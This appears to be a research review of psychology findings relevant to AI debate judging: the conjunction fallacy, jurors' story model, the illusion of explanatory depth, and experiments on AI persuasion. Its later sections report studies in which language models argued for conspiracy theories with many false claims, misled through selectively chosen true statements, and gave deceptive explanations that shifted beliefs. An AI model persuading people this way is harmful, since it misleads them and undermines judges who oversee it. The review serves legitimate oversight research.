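Tversky and Kahneman attributed the fallacy to representativeness, which is how well a case matches one's mental picture of a category or how naturally an outcome follows from a situation. They proposed that people judge how well Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller and give that as the probability. In support, the average rankings of the statements by probability and by resemblance had a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers replaced the description with only the fact that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. The theory explains which details will make a claim seem more probable but gives no formula for how much.

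A second explanation is that people average the probabilities of the parts when they should multiply. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Linda is a bank teller and an 80% chance that she is a feminist, a simple average gives a 45% chance that she is both, although that chance can't exceed 10%. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a paper on people's sense of number and their judgments of probability, cites several studies in which people often combined probabilities as a weighted average.

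Averaging the probabilities of the separate claims can't fully explain the conjunction fallacy, as Tversky and Kahneman showed with a problem about heart attacks. They asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man, Mr F., was more likely to have had a heart attack or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% committed the fallacy by choosing the second. The rate fell to 29% when the added claim was that an unrelated man, Mr G., was over 55. The separate probabilities were the same in both versions, so averaging predicts the same fallacy rate, but the second version removed the link between age and heart attacks.

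According to the third explanation, people respond to confirmation, which is how much the evidence raises the probability of a claim. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, suggest that people who commit the fallacy are typically guided by a sound assessment of confirmation, although they were asked about probability. For example, Linda's description makes it much more likely that she is a feminist, but hardly changes the probability that she owns a telephone, which is high anyway. If people average probabilities, "bank teller and owns a telephone" should be at least as tempting as "bank teller and feminist", but if they respond to confirmation, it should be much less tempting.

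Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) ran four studies that separated the two properties in this way, and the results consistently favoured confirmation. Critics had earlier concluded from experiments that confirmation had only a weak influence, but supporters of the theory disputed this.

The last explanation attributes the fallacy to random error. *Surprisingly Rational* proposes a model in which people's estimates follow probability theory but vary at random, for instance because people misread some of the cases they recall. If the true chances are 5% for A and 4% for A and B together, small errors will often reverse the order. The model correctly predicts that the fallacy is more common when one of the claims being combined is much more probable than the other. But if both estimates are equally noisy, people should rank the less probable option higher no more than about half the time, whereas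 85% of students chose the feminist bank teller. Costello and Watts have since extended the model to account for such high rates.

More than one of these processes may cause the fallacy. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* attributes it to both averaging and confirmation. Confirmation would help a debater a great deal, because a debater can choose details that the known facts already seem to support, whereas random error would help little because a debater can't direct it.

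### Whether people misunderstand the question

Some critics argue that people often make no error, because they give a sensible answer to the question as they understand it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence" in ordinary language. Listeners also expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. Linda's description is irrelevant if the question is only about the conjunction rule, so people reasonably look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant.

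To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave 18 students in Munich the Linda problem and then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. In another experiment, some students first judged how typical Linda was of each group, so they had already used the description before they were asked about probability. The fallacy rate was 59% among these students and 88% among those asked only about probability. When 20 other students were asked how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each statement, none committed the fallacy.

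The last result might also arise because counts help people see that one group lies inside another, as Tversky and Kahneman had proposed after finding a similar improvement. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also acknowledge that people commit fewer violations when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements, which accounts for nearly half of the difference.

Researchers can test for the conjunction fallacy without using the word "probable" by asking people to bet. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked students to bet on a sequence of colours appearing somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can't appear unless the shorter sequence does. Among students who played for a real prize of 25 dollars, 65% chose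 the longer sequence. Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, found the fallacy as often with bets as with questions about probability. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, worded the bets to keep people from reading "A" as "A and not B", and the fallacy was still frequent.

### An experiment planned by both sides

The word "and" is ambiguous too. "We invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. In an unpublished experiment from 1997, Hertwig asked separate groups of 30 students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". The fallacy disappeared when the question said "bank tellers who are active feminists", for which the average was 125.

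Kahneman doubted that people had misread "and", so he and Hertwig planned new experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They reported this adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They asked separate groups how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, were bank tellers and feminists, or were bank tellers and are feminists. Hertwig expected the wording "and are" to remove the effect, and Kahneman expected it to persist. The table gives the average estimates from this study and from a replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021).

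| Experiment | Other categories judged alongside | Bank tellers | "And" | "And are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, third | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 replication | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's held in the second, in which people judged one category on its own. Nobody had expected this result. Kahneman suggested that judging a single category encourages people to analyse its wording, while judging several encourages them to compare Linda with stereotypes. Hertwig pointed out that adding the other categories had lowered the estimates for bank tellers but barely changed those for the "and are" category, so the choice of categories might create or remove the effect.

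The replication tested 1,032 Americans online, with no other categories. The effect appeared with both phrases (*d* of about 0.5 each), and the phrases did not differ reliably. This result contradicts the second experiment and counts against the idea that people misread "and". Tentori (2012), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, reached the same conclusion from two further experiments that checked how people understood the word.

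Yet the replication found no effect for James, the rebellious son of artists from the 2001 experiments. People estimated that 18.4 of 100 men like him were Republicans, and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James did not seem artistic enough, since people estimated that only 36 of 100 such men were artists, while 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists. The fallacy is therefore real, but it depends on how well the added detail fits the description, and a debater can choose a detail that fits.

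### Jurors and stories

In most of these experiments, people compare single statements, whereas a debate judge weighs whole accounts, much as jurors do. In the story model that Pennington and Hastie proposed in the 1980s, jurors connect the testimony into a sequence of causes, motives and actions, and fill gaps with what they know about similar events. They then learn the possible verdicts and choose the one that best matches their story. They are more confident when the story covers the evidence, is coherent and has no good rival.

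In a 1988 experiment, Pennington and Hastie tested whether the order of evidence affects the verdict. Mock jurors heard a summary of a murder trial in which one man had stabbed another after a quarrel in a bar. All jurors heard the same evidence, but each side's evidence came either in story order, following the events as that side said they had happened, or in witness order, grouped by who gave the testimony. The table shows the share of jurors who found the defendant guilty of murder.

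| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

When only one side presented its evidence in story order, the conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher if that side was the prosecution than if it was the defense. The facts were constant, so the difference must have come from arranging them to make a story easier to construct. But when both sides used the same order, the rate was about 60% whichever order it was, so a good story seems to help mainly when the opponent doesn't tell one.

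The experiment can't show whether stories make jurors less accurate, because no verdict was independently known to be correct. Story order could help people understand a true account as much as a false one. The experiment also rearranged existing evidence, while a dishonest debater might invent the missing parts of a story.

### Detailed falsehoods and truths with many steps

An attractive falsehood therefore doesn't have to be simple, even though people often prefer explanations with fewer causes. In the medical test debate, a dishonest debater could say that the patient has the disease, that it explains why she has been tired since spring, and that she probably inherited it from her mother. If the judge has no evidence for the tiredness or the inheritance, each added detail makes the account less probable. The account may still be more persuasive than "she tested positive, so she is ill".

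A true answer with many steps may not seem improbable. Tversky and Kahneman report that in earlier studies people generally overestimated the chance that several things are all true, so a judge may put the chance that all five of the honest debater's claims are true above 77%. They also note that imagining a sequence of events makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This could help an honest debater whose steps form a clear causal story, but probably not one whose steps are separate technical facts. None of these experiments tested that comparison.

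The clearer disadvantage is that an opponent can attack a single step. Suppose the dishonest debater says that nobody takes a medical test without a reason, so the patient must have had symptoms. If the judge now gives the claim that she had none a 50% chance, the probability that all five claims are true falls from 77% to about 41%:

$$0.95^4\times 0.5\approx 0.407$$

Refuting this step wouldn't show that the right answer is 90%, but a judge choosing between two answers may treat it as if it did. The honest debater can attack details too, but the dishonest debater can drop the details about tiredness and the mother and still claim that a positive result means disease. The honest debater needs all five steps to defend the exact figure. An argument made of several independent reasons, each sufficient on its own, does not have this weakness.

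Judges may be able to resist the appeal of detail if they consider each part separately. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both had had one and were over 55. Of these students, 65% committed the conjunction fallacy, but the rate fell to 31% when students estimated the percentage over 55 first. It fell to 25% when the questions asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

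Explaining the rule had mixed results. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. The valid one said that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other said that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Of these students, 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing. When 88 students saw similar arguments about the coloured die, 76% chose the valid one. This task is close to what a debate judge does, and whether most students chose the valid argument depended on the subject, even though the logical point was the same.

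## The illusion of explanatory depth

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how well one understands the way something works. People usually discover their mistake only when they try to write the explanation down. Someone who finds an argument convincing may likewise be unable to explain why it works, and may not realize this. A debate judge rarely has to write such an explanation, and a judge who feels they have understood an argument has little reason to ask another question about it.

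### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They explained in writing, step by step, how four of these work, and each step had to lead to the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

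Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) followed much the same steps in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* and collected a new rating after each one. They asked participants, for example, how pulling the handle of a manual air pump makes air enter the chamber. After reading the expert's explanation, participants rated how well they had understood the pump before reading it and how well they understood it now.

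People rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, though the drop can be modest. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reports that people's average rating of their understanding of government policies fell from 3.82 to 3.45 after they tried to explain them. The first rating was already slightly below the middle of the scale, so most of these people had not thought of themselves as experts.

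Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion mainly for causal knowledge of how devices and natural phenomena work. It was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for stories, such as film plots. It was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found the same contrast between devices and procedures in schoolchildren.

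The result for stories is less certain than the one for procedures. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis based on six preregistered experiments, found the illusion for familiar film plots but again not for common procedures. The last experiment included procedures among the things people rated and found no illusion at all, so the size of the illusion may depend on what else people are asked about.

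### Why people overlook the gaps

People can easily test whether they know a fact such as the capital of Peru, because they either remember it or don't. An explanation has no clear end, because each answer can raise another question. Someone can say that a zipper closes because the slider pushes the teeth together, and then wonder why the teeth stay together and why they separate when the slider moves back. Keil (2006), in *Explanation and Understanding*, points out that explanations are always incomplete and that people have difficulty detecting the gaps.

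One proposed cause is that people mistake seeing or naming a device's parts for understanding its mechanism. They can see and name a zipper's slider and teeth, and this feels like knowing how the parts work together. They may also confuse what a device does with how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that English speakers use the same question for both. Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry sound.

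Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this explanation with 83 students, who explained a zipper and an air pump. Some first rated how well they understood each object in general, as in the original study, while others rated how well they understood its physical workings. Asking about physical workings reduced the illusion by about 0.6 standard deviations and removed it for the pump. At least part of the original effect therefore arises because people answer an easier question than the researchers intended.

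In the same experiment, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked some students to list things similar to a zipper or a pump and say how they differed. They expected the comparison to help the students give deeper explanations. The explanations stayed shallow, and the illusion grew, especially for the zipper. The experiment used only two objects, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to be careful with analogies, which debaters often use.

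People may also mistake having access to knowledge for having it. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, describes how people make up for their sketchy theories by relying on others who know more. This works well as long as they remember whose knowledge it is. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, people may believe that they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. The essay adds that trust in the source can make this worse if people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. A debate judge has similar access because the whole argument is on the screen. The judge may be able to scroll back to the step about the 89 healthy people who test positive without being able to say why it matters.

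### How it differs from overconfidence and fluency

People don't overrate every kind of knowledge to a similar extent, as they would if they were simply overconfident, so Rozenblit and Keil treated the illusion as specific to explanations. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect of explaining is less specific. In three preregistered studies, people who tried to explain one thing then reported knowing less about others. After explaining a zipper, for instance, they rated their understanding of how snow forms lower, even though thinking about zippers can't have revealed a gap in their knowledge of snow.

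The Waterloo thesis proposes that when people fail to explain something, they notice gaps in their knowledge of it and also feel less knowledgeable about most other things for a while. To separate these two effects, the thesis used ChatGPT to score the explanations. For the items people explained, the drop in their ratings was related to how far they had overestimated their ability to explain. This was not true of the other items, where the drop seems to have been a general loss of confidence.

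The illusion also differs from processing fluency. The word "zipper" is as easy to read after a failed explanation as before it, so ease of reading can't explain the fall in ratings. Fluency, like the feeling of rightness that keeps people from checking their first answers, is a feeling about a statement or an answer, whereas the illusion is a false belief about one's own knowledge. The two could still be related, because an easily read explanation may make people think they have understood it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that scientists may be affected too.

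### Explaining a policy

Fernbach and colleagues asked whether people hold extreme political views partly because they think they understand policies better than they do. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each then explained how two of them work. Participants also gave their position on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), some of them both before and after explaining and the rest only after. If *r* is that rating, the extremity of the position is its distance from the midpoint:

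$$\text{extremity}=|r-4|$$

Among people who rated their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. They might have felt obliged to sound more moderate after giving a poor explanation, so the researchers also looked at people who rated their position only once, after explaining. Their average was 1.19, lower than the first group's initial 1.41.

Fernbach and colleagues concluded that explaining made people less certain and therefore more moderate. They measured certainty only after the explanation, so they could not show directly that certainty fell. They did find that people whose rated understanding fell further tended to be less certain of their position (*r* = 0.31).

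Explaining a policy seemed to affect people differently from listing reasons for their view of it. In the second experiment, 112 people either explained how a policy works or listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Those who listed reasons lowered their ratings of their own understanding by less, and their positions did not change. In the third, 92 people did one of the two tasks and could give a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people who started with the most extreme positions, those who explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who listed reasons.

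These results suggested an easy way to calm political arguments, but the statistical evidence for moderation was thin. The comparison between groups in the first experiment was right at the usual threshold for significance, and so was the comparison between explanations and reasons in the second.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, then tried to reproduce the second and third experiments in preregistered replications with much larger samples (306 and 405 people for the second, 343 for the third). People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions became no more moderate, and they favoured their own political side as much as before. None of the key effects reached significance. Crawford and Ruscio did reproduce the older finding that people who justify a belief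 come to hold it more strongly.

Later attempts to change attitudes in this way have also disappointed. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) found, as quoted by FORRT, that positions were more extreme when people articulated their understanding of a policy. *I Know That I Know Nothing* (Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo) tested the related idea that exposing the illusion would make people less prejudiced against groups whose views they don't share. Its preregistered experiment with 296 people did not support this idea.

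Other teams have reproduced the fall in felt understanding several times, but the change in attitudes is probably not real, or at least not reliable. This makes sense for politics, because a person can admit that they don't know how a flat tax would work and still support it because they think it is fair. A judge's view on a factual question depends less on values, so a loss of felt understanding might affect it more, but we can't tell from the policy experiments whether it does.

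### Understanding borrowed from a speaker

In all these studies, people overrated what they already knew. A debate judge, by contrast, gets the explanation from someone else. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that this makes the problem worse. It describes learners as particularly prone to overestimate their understanding just after receiving an explanation, partly because they assume that if they understand what happens, they also understand the mechanism behind it.

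The best-known evidence comes from science journalism. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues had people without expertise read some articles written for the general public and others written for experts. The sample was 73 Germans with a range of educational backgrounds, according to Fradera's account for the British Psychological Society. Readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles than with those in the expert articles, and were more confident in their judgments of them. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports that they also felt less need to ask someone who knew more. The researchers call this the easiness effect, and suggest that a simplified account can give readers the impression that they already understand the subject fairly completely.

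Some of that confidence may be justified, because a reader who has understood an article can judge it better than one who hasn't. The articles were also real, so the two kinds probably differed in more than difficulty, for example in how many doubts and exceptions they mentioned. But it is a bad sign for debate that people were less inclined to consult an expert after reading the popular articles. Those articles had left details out, and a reader can't tell from the article alone whether those details would have changed the conclusion.

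*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations written by AI systems. A language model answered multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and history, along with trivia questions, and explained each answer. Participants read the explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

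They measured discernment by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | AUC for the model's own confidence | AUC for people who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
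| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they were also overconfident overall. This overconfidence may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, and participants could reasonably have expected them to do better.

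The effect of length does not have this problem. In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, about nine words long, gave no reasons and said only how sure the model was of its answer. Each question appeared at every length, but to different people. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no reasons.

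Longer explanations did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no difference. Longer explanations therefore biased participants towards answering "true". When participants read the model's answer before choosing their own, they agreed with it 82% of the time, and those who disagreed were right less often than the model.

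When Steyvers and colleagues considered only cases in which the model's wording matched its confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low-probability answer, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. A debate judge would at least have a rival answer to turn to, but a dishonest debater has no reason to admit uncertainty.

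These models are several generations old, and the questions were short. Newer systems write better explanations and make fewer mistakes on questions like these. It is hard to say which change would matter more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues start from the same worry that wrong answers can sound fluent and convincing enough for people to rely on them.

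### The question a judge doesn't ask

Suppose the dishonest debater in the medical test debate explains how the test works. Diseased cells release a protein into the blood, a chemical in the test strip binds to that protein, and the strip changes colour. The debater says this happens in 90% of people who are ill and concludes that a positive result means a 90% chance of disease. Everything before that conclusion can be true and clearly explained. The judge now understands how the strip works and may feel that they also understand what a positive result means.

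Asking how many of the people who take the test are ill would expose the error. But nothing in the explanation prompts the judge to ask this, because the explanation seems complete without that number. Even if the honest debater raises the question, the judge may treat it as just another detail about a test they think they understand.

The research also gives some reason to expect a judge's confidence to follow the clarity of the last explanation they read. If a clear account makes people feel that the picture is complete, each debater's turn could produce that feeling again, and the debater who speaks last would benefit. This is a guess, since none of these experiments gave people two rival explanations and varied their order. Researchers could test it by recording judges' confidence during debates and swapping the order of the final turns.

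### Making judges restate the argument

One possible remedy is to have the judge write out each argument in their own words before giving a verdict. There is good evidence that this would reduce an inflated sense of understanding, but much weaker evidence that it would improve verdicts.

One difficulty is that the loss of confidence is partly general. Let *p* be the probability that a judge gives to one of two answers, and suppose that restating the arguments moves it a fraction of the way back towards one half:

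$$p'=\tfrac{1}{2}+k\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right),\qquad 0<k<1$$

If *k* were 0.5, a judge who was 80% sure of the wrong answer would become 65% sure but would still choose it. Restating can change the verdict only if it weakens the bad argument more than the good one. The Waterloo thesis gives some reason to hope that it does, because people's ratings fell further for the things they had overestimated most. Lower confidence could also be useful without changing any verdicts if the organizer responds to it, for example by extending the debate or calling in a second judge.

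Restating the arguments could also backfire. If the true argument is harder to put into words, the judge would lose more confidence in the honest debater. Humiston and Rand (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, also warn that people may become harder to persuade once the illusion has been exposed. That would help when a debater is lying, but it would hurt an honest debater who has to talk the judge out of a wrong first guess.

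The wording of the instruction probably matters a good deal. Asking judges to "explain why you believe this answer" invites the kind of justification that, in Crawford and Ruscio's replications, strengthened people's beliefs, while asking them to "explain how the argument gets from the test's figures to 90%" requires the missing mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz similarly found that people judged their understanding more accurately when the question specified what they were supposed to understand.

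Judges with the transcript in front of them might also restate an argument by rearranging its sentences. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure guarded against this with a question that nobody could answer without knowing the mechanism. For the medical test, an organizer could ask what a positive result would mean if the disease were ten times rarer. A judge who is only repeating the 90% argument will say that nothing changes, because the test still detects 90% of cases. A judge who has followed the honest debater's count will know that someone who tests positive would be much less likely to have the disease. If the organizer doesn't understand the subject, one of the debaters would have to supply the question.

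## How people respond to a single AI speaker: detail, truth and persuasion

A judge who can restate an argument accurately may still not know whether its factual claims are true. Researchers have studied this problem by having people talk to a single AI system that argues unopposed for one side. The set-up resembles consultancy, except that participants report how their beliefs or opinions changed instead of accepting or rejecting an answer. These experiments show whether detailed, accurate arguments can change people's minds and whether detailed, inaccurate ones work just as well.

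### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether evidence could weaken beliefs that many psychologists thought resistant to it. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, whose replies answered their evidence and were often hundreds of words long. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

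The two experiments included 2,190 people. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. Participants who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief. When the researchers asked participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, they found no reliable change since the end of the conversation. Yet only 27% of those who had discussed their theory in that experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still believed it, as Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* notes in reporting criticism from the psychologist Robbie Sutton.

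*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested a similar conversation in an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The effect was smaller (*d* = 0.38). People in the control group either discussed something unrelated or read a fact sheet.

A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims from a sample of the 2024 conversations and found 127 true and one misleading. A long and largely accurate argument can therefore change firm beliefs. But the 2024 experiments don't show whether accuracy helped, because the model never argued for a false conclusion at similar length and detail.

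### Which part of the conversation mattered

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked. The table gives results from their first experiment, with 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
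| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed reliably from the standard one. In that version, the model still stated that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed evidence, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

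Shorter replies persuaded people at least as well as long ones, so the amount of text alone does not explain the persuasion. But the shorter replies still averaged nearly 200 words. The experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half the standard effect, so it may have missed smaller ones. The "debate" version changed only how the researchers described the exchange, and the participant was the AI's only opponent.

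In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the participant lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about something else. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a preregistered experiment with 955 people in which belief also fell when participants thought the AI was human.

### Using the same method to promote a falsehood

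An AI can also raise belief in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against it. In the first of their four experiments, average belief started at 55 out of 100, so participants resembled a judge who finds two answers about equally likely. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows how many points each model moved belief in the direction it argued for, and how many of its claims for the theory were false.

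| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

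When the models were free to lie, the truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, people rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory. But 16% of those who heard the case against the theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Another model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, and lowered belief by 14.0 points.

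Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of its arguments for a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds, but made little difference to the effect of its arguments against one. The drop was partly because the model did not argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations. When it did, it still raised belief, because a speaker can mislead people by choosing which true statements to make and leaving out context. In the medical test example, "the test detects 90% of people who are ill" is true, so a fact-checker who looked only at that sentence would find nothing wrong.

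Both sides used the same kind of conversation, but the model determined the content and length of its arguments. The experiments therefore compare the arguments it produced for each side, which were not matched for length or detail.

Participants were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory increased the share who would post against it by 22 percentage points, while arguments for it had little effect on posting, even with models that raised belief considerably. The researchers suggest that people take more care when they might spread something false. A judge who has to defend a verdict publicly might also take more care, but the experiment did not test this.

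### More claims and less accuracy

Experiments on political opinions help show what makes a speaker persuasive, even though political questions have no agreed right answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants, on how well 19 language models could change British adults' views on 707 political issues. The researchers used AI systems to count and check the models' factual claims, about 467,000 in total, and the accuracy ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (*r* = 0.84).

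Researchers gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Reframing the issue in terms of the participant's moral values did worse than that simple instruction.

Across the strategies, each extra factual claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Models made 5.6 claims per conversation on average, and 22.1 in the conditions that the researchers identified as most persuasive. If the relationship held exactly, the difference in persuasion would be

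$$0.30\times(22.1-5.6)\approx 5.0\text{ points}$$

The researchers estimated the actual difference at 6.5 points, so the number of claims could account for much of it. But 29.7% of the claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The study did not compare arguments for true and false conclusions, so it can't show whether truth has an advantage.

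*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could earn cash bonuses. Each participant talked to either a debater or an AI, so the two never argued against each other. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In a separate experiment, participants could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. AI raised donations by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

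The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

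Participants hardly noticed whether a speaker's claims were accurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with how much they thought the speaker had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). Most of the AI's influence on political opinions faded after five to ten months, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less for a debate judge, who would usually give a verdict soon after reading the arguments.

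### Honest and deceptive explanations of similar length

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) made the best-matched comparison of true and false arguments in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, published in 2025 as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They used GPT-3, an older model, to write one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines and 28 trivia statements. The two kinds did not differ reliably in word count, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity. Each of the 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read the AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then revise their rating.

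Deceptive explanations changed ratings of headlines more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But the researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and it measures only the size of each change, not its direction. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by one point but lower it by three. If most people start out closer to the right answer, deceptive explanations could produce larger changes even if people trusted both kinds equally.

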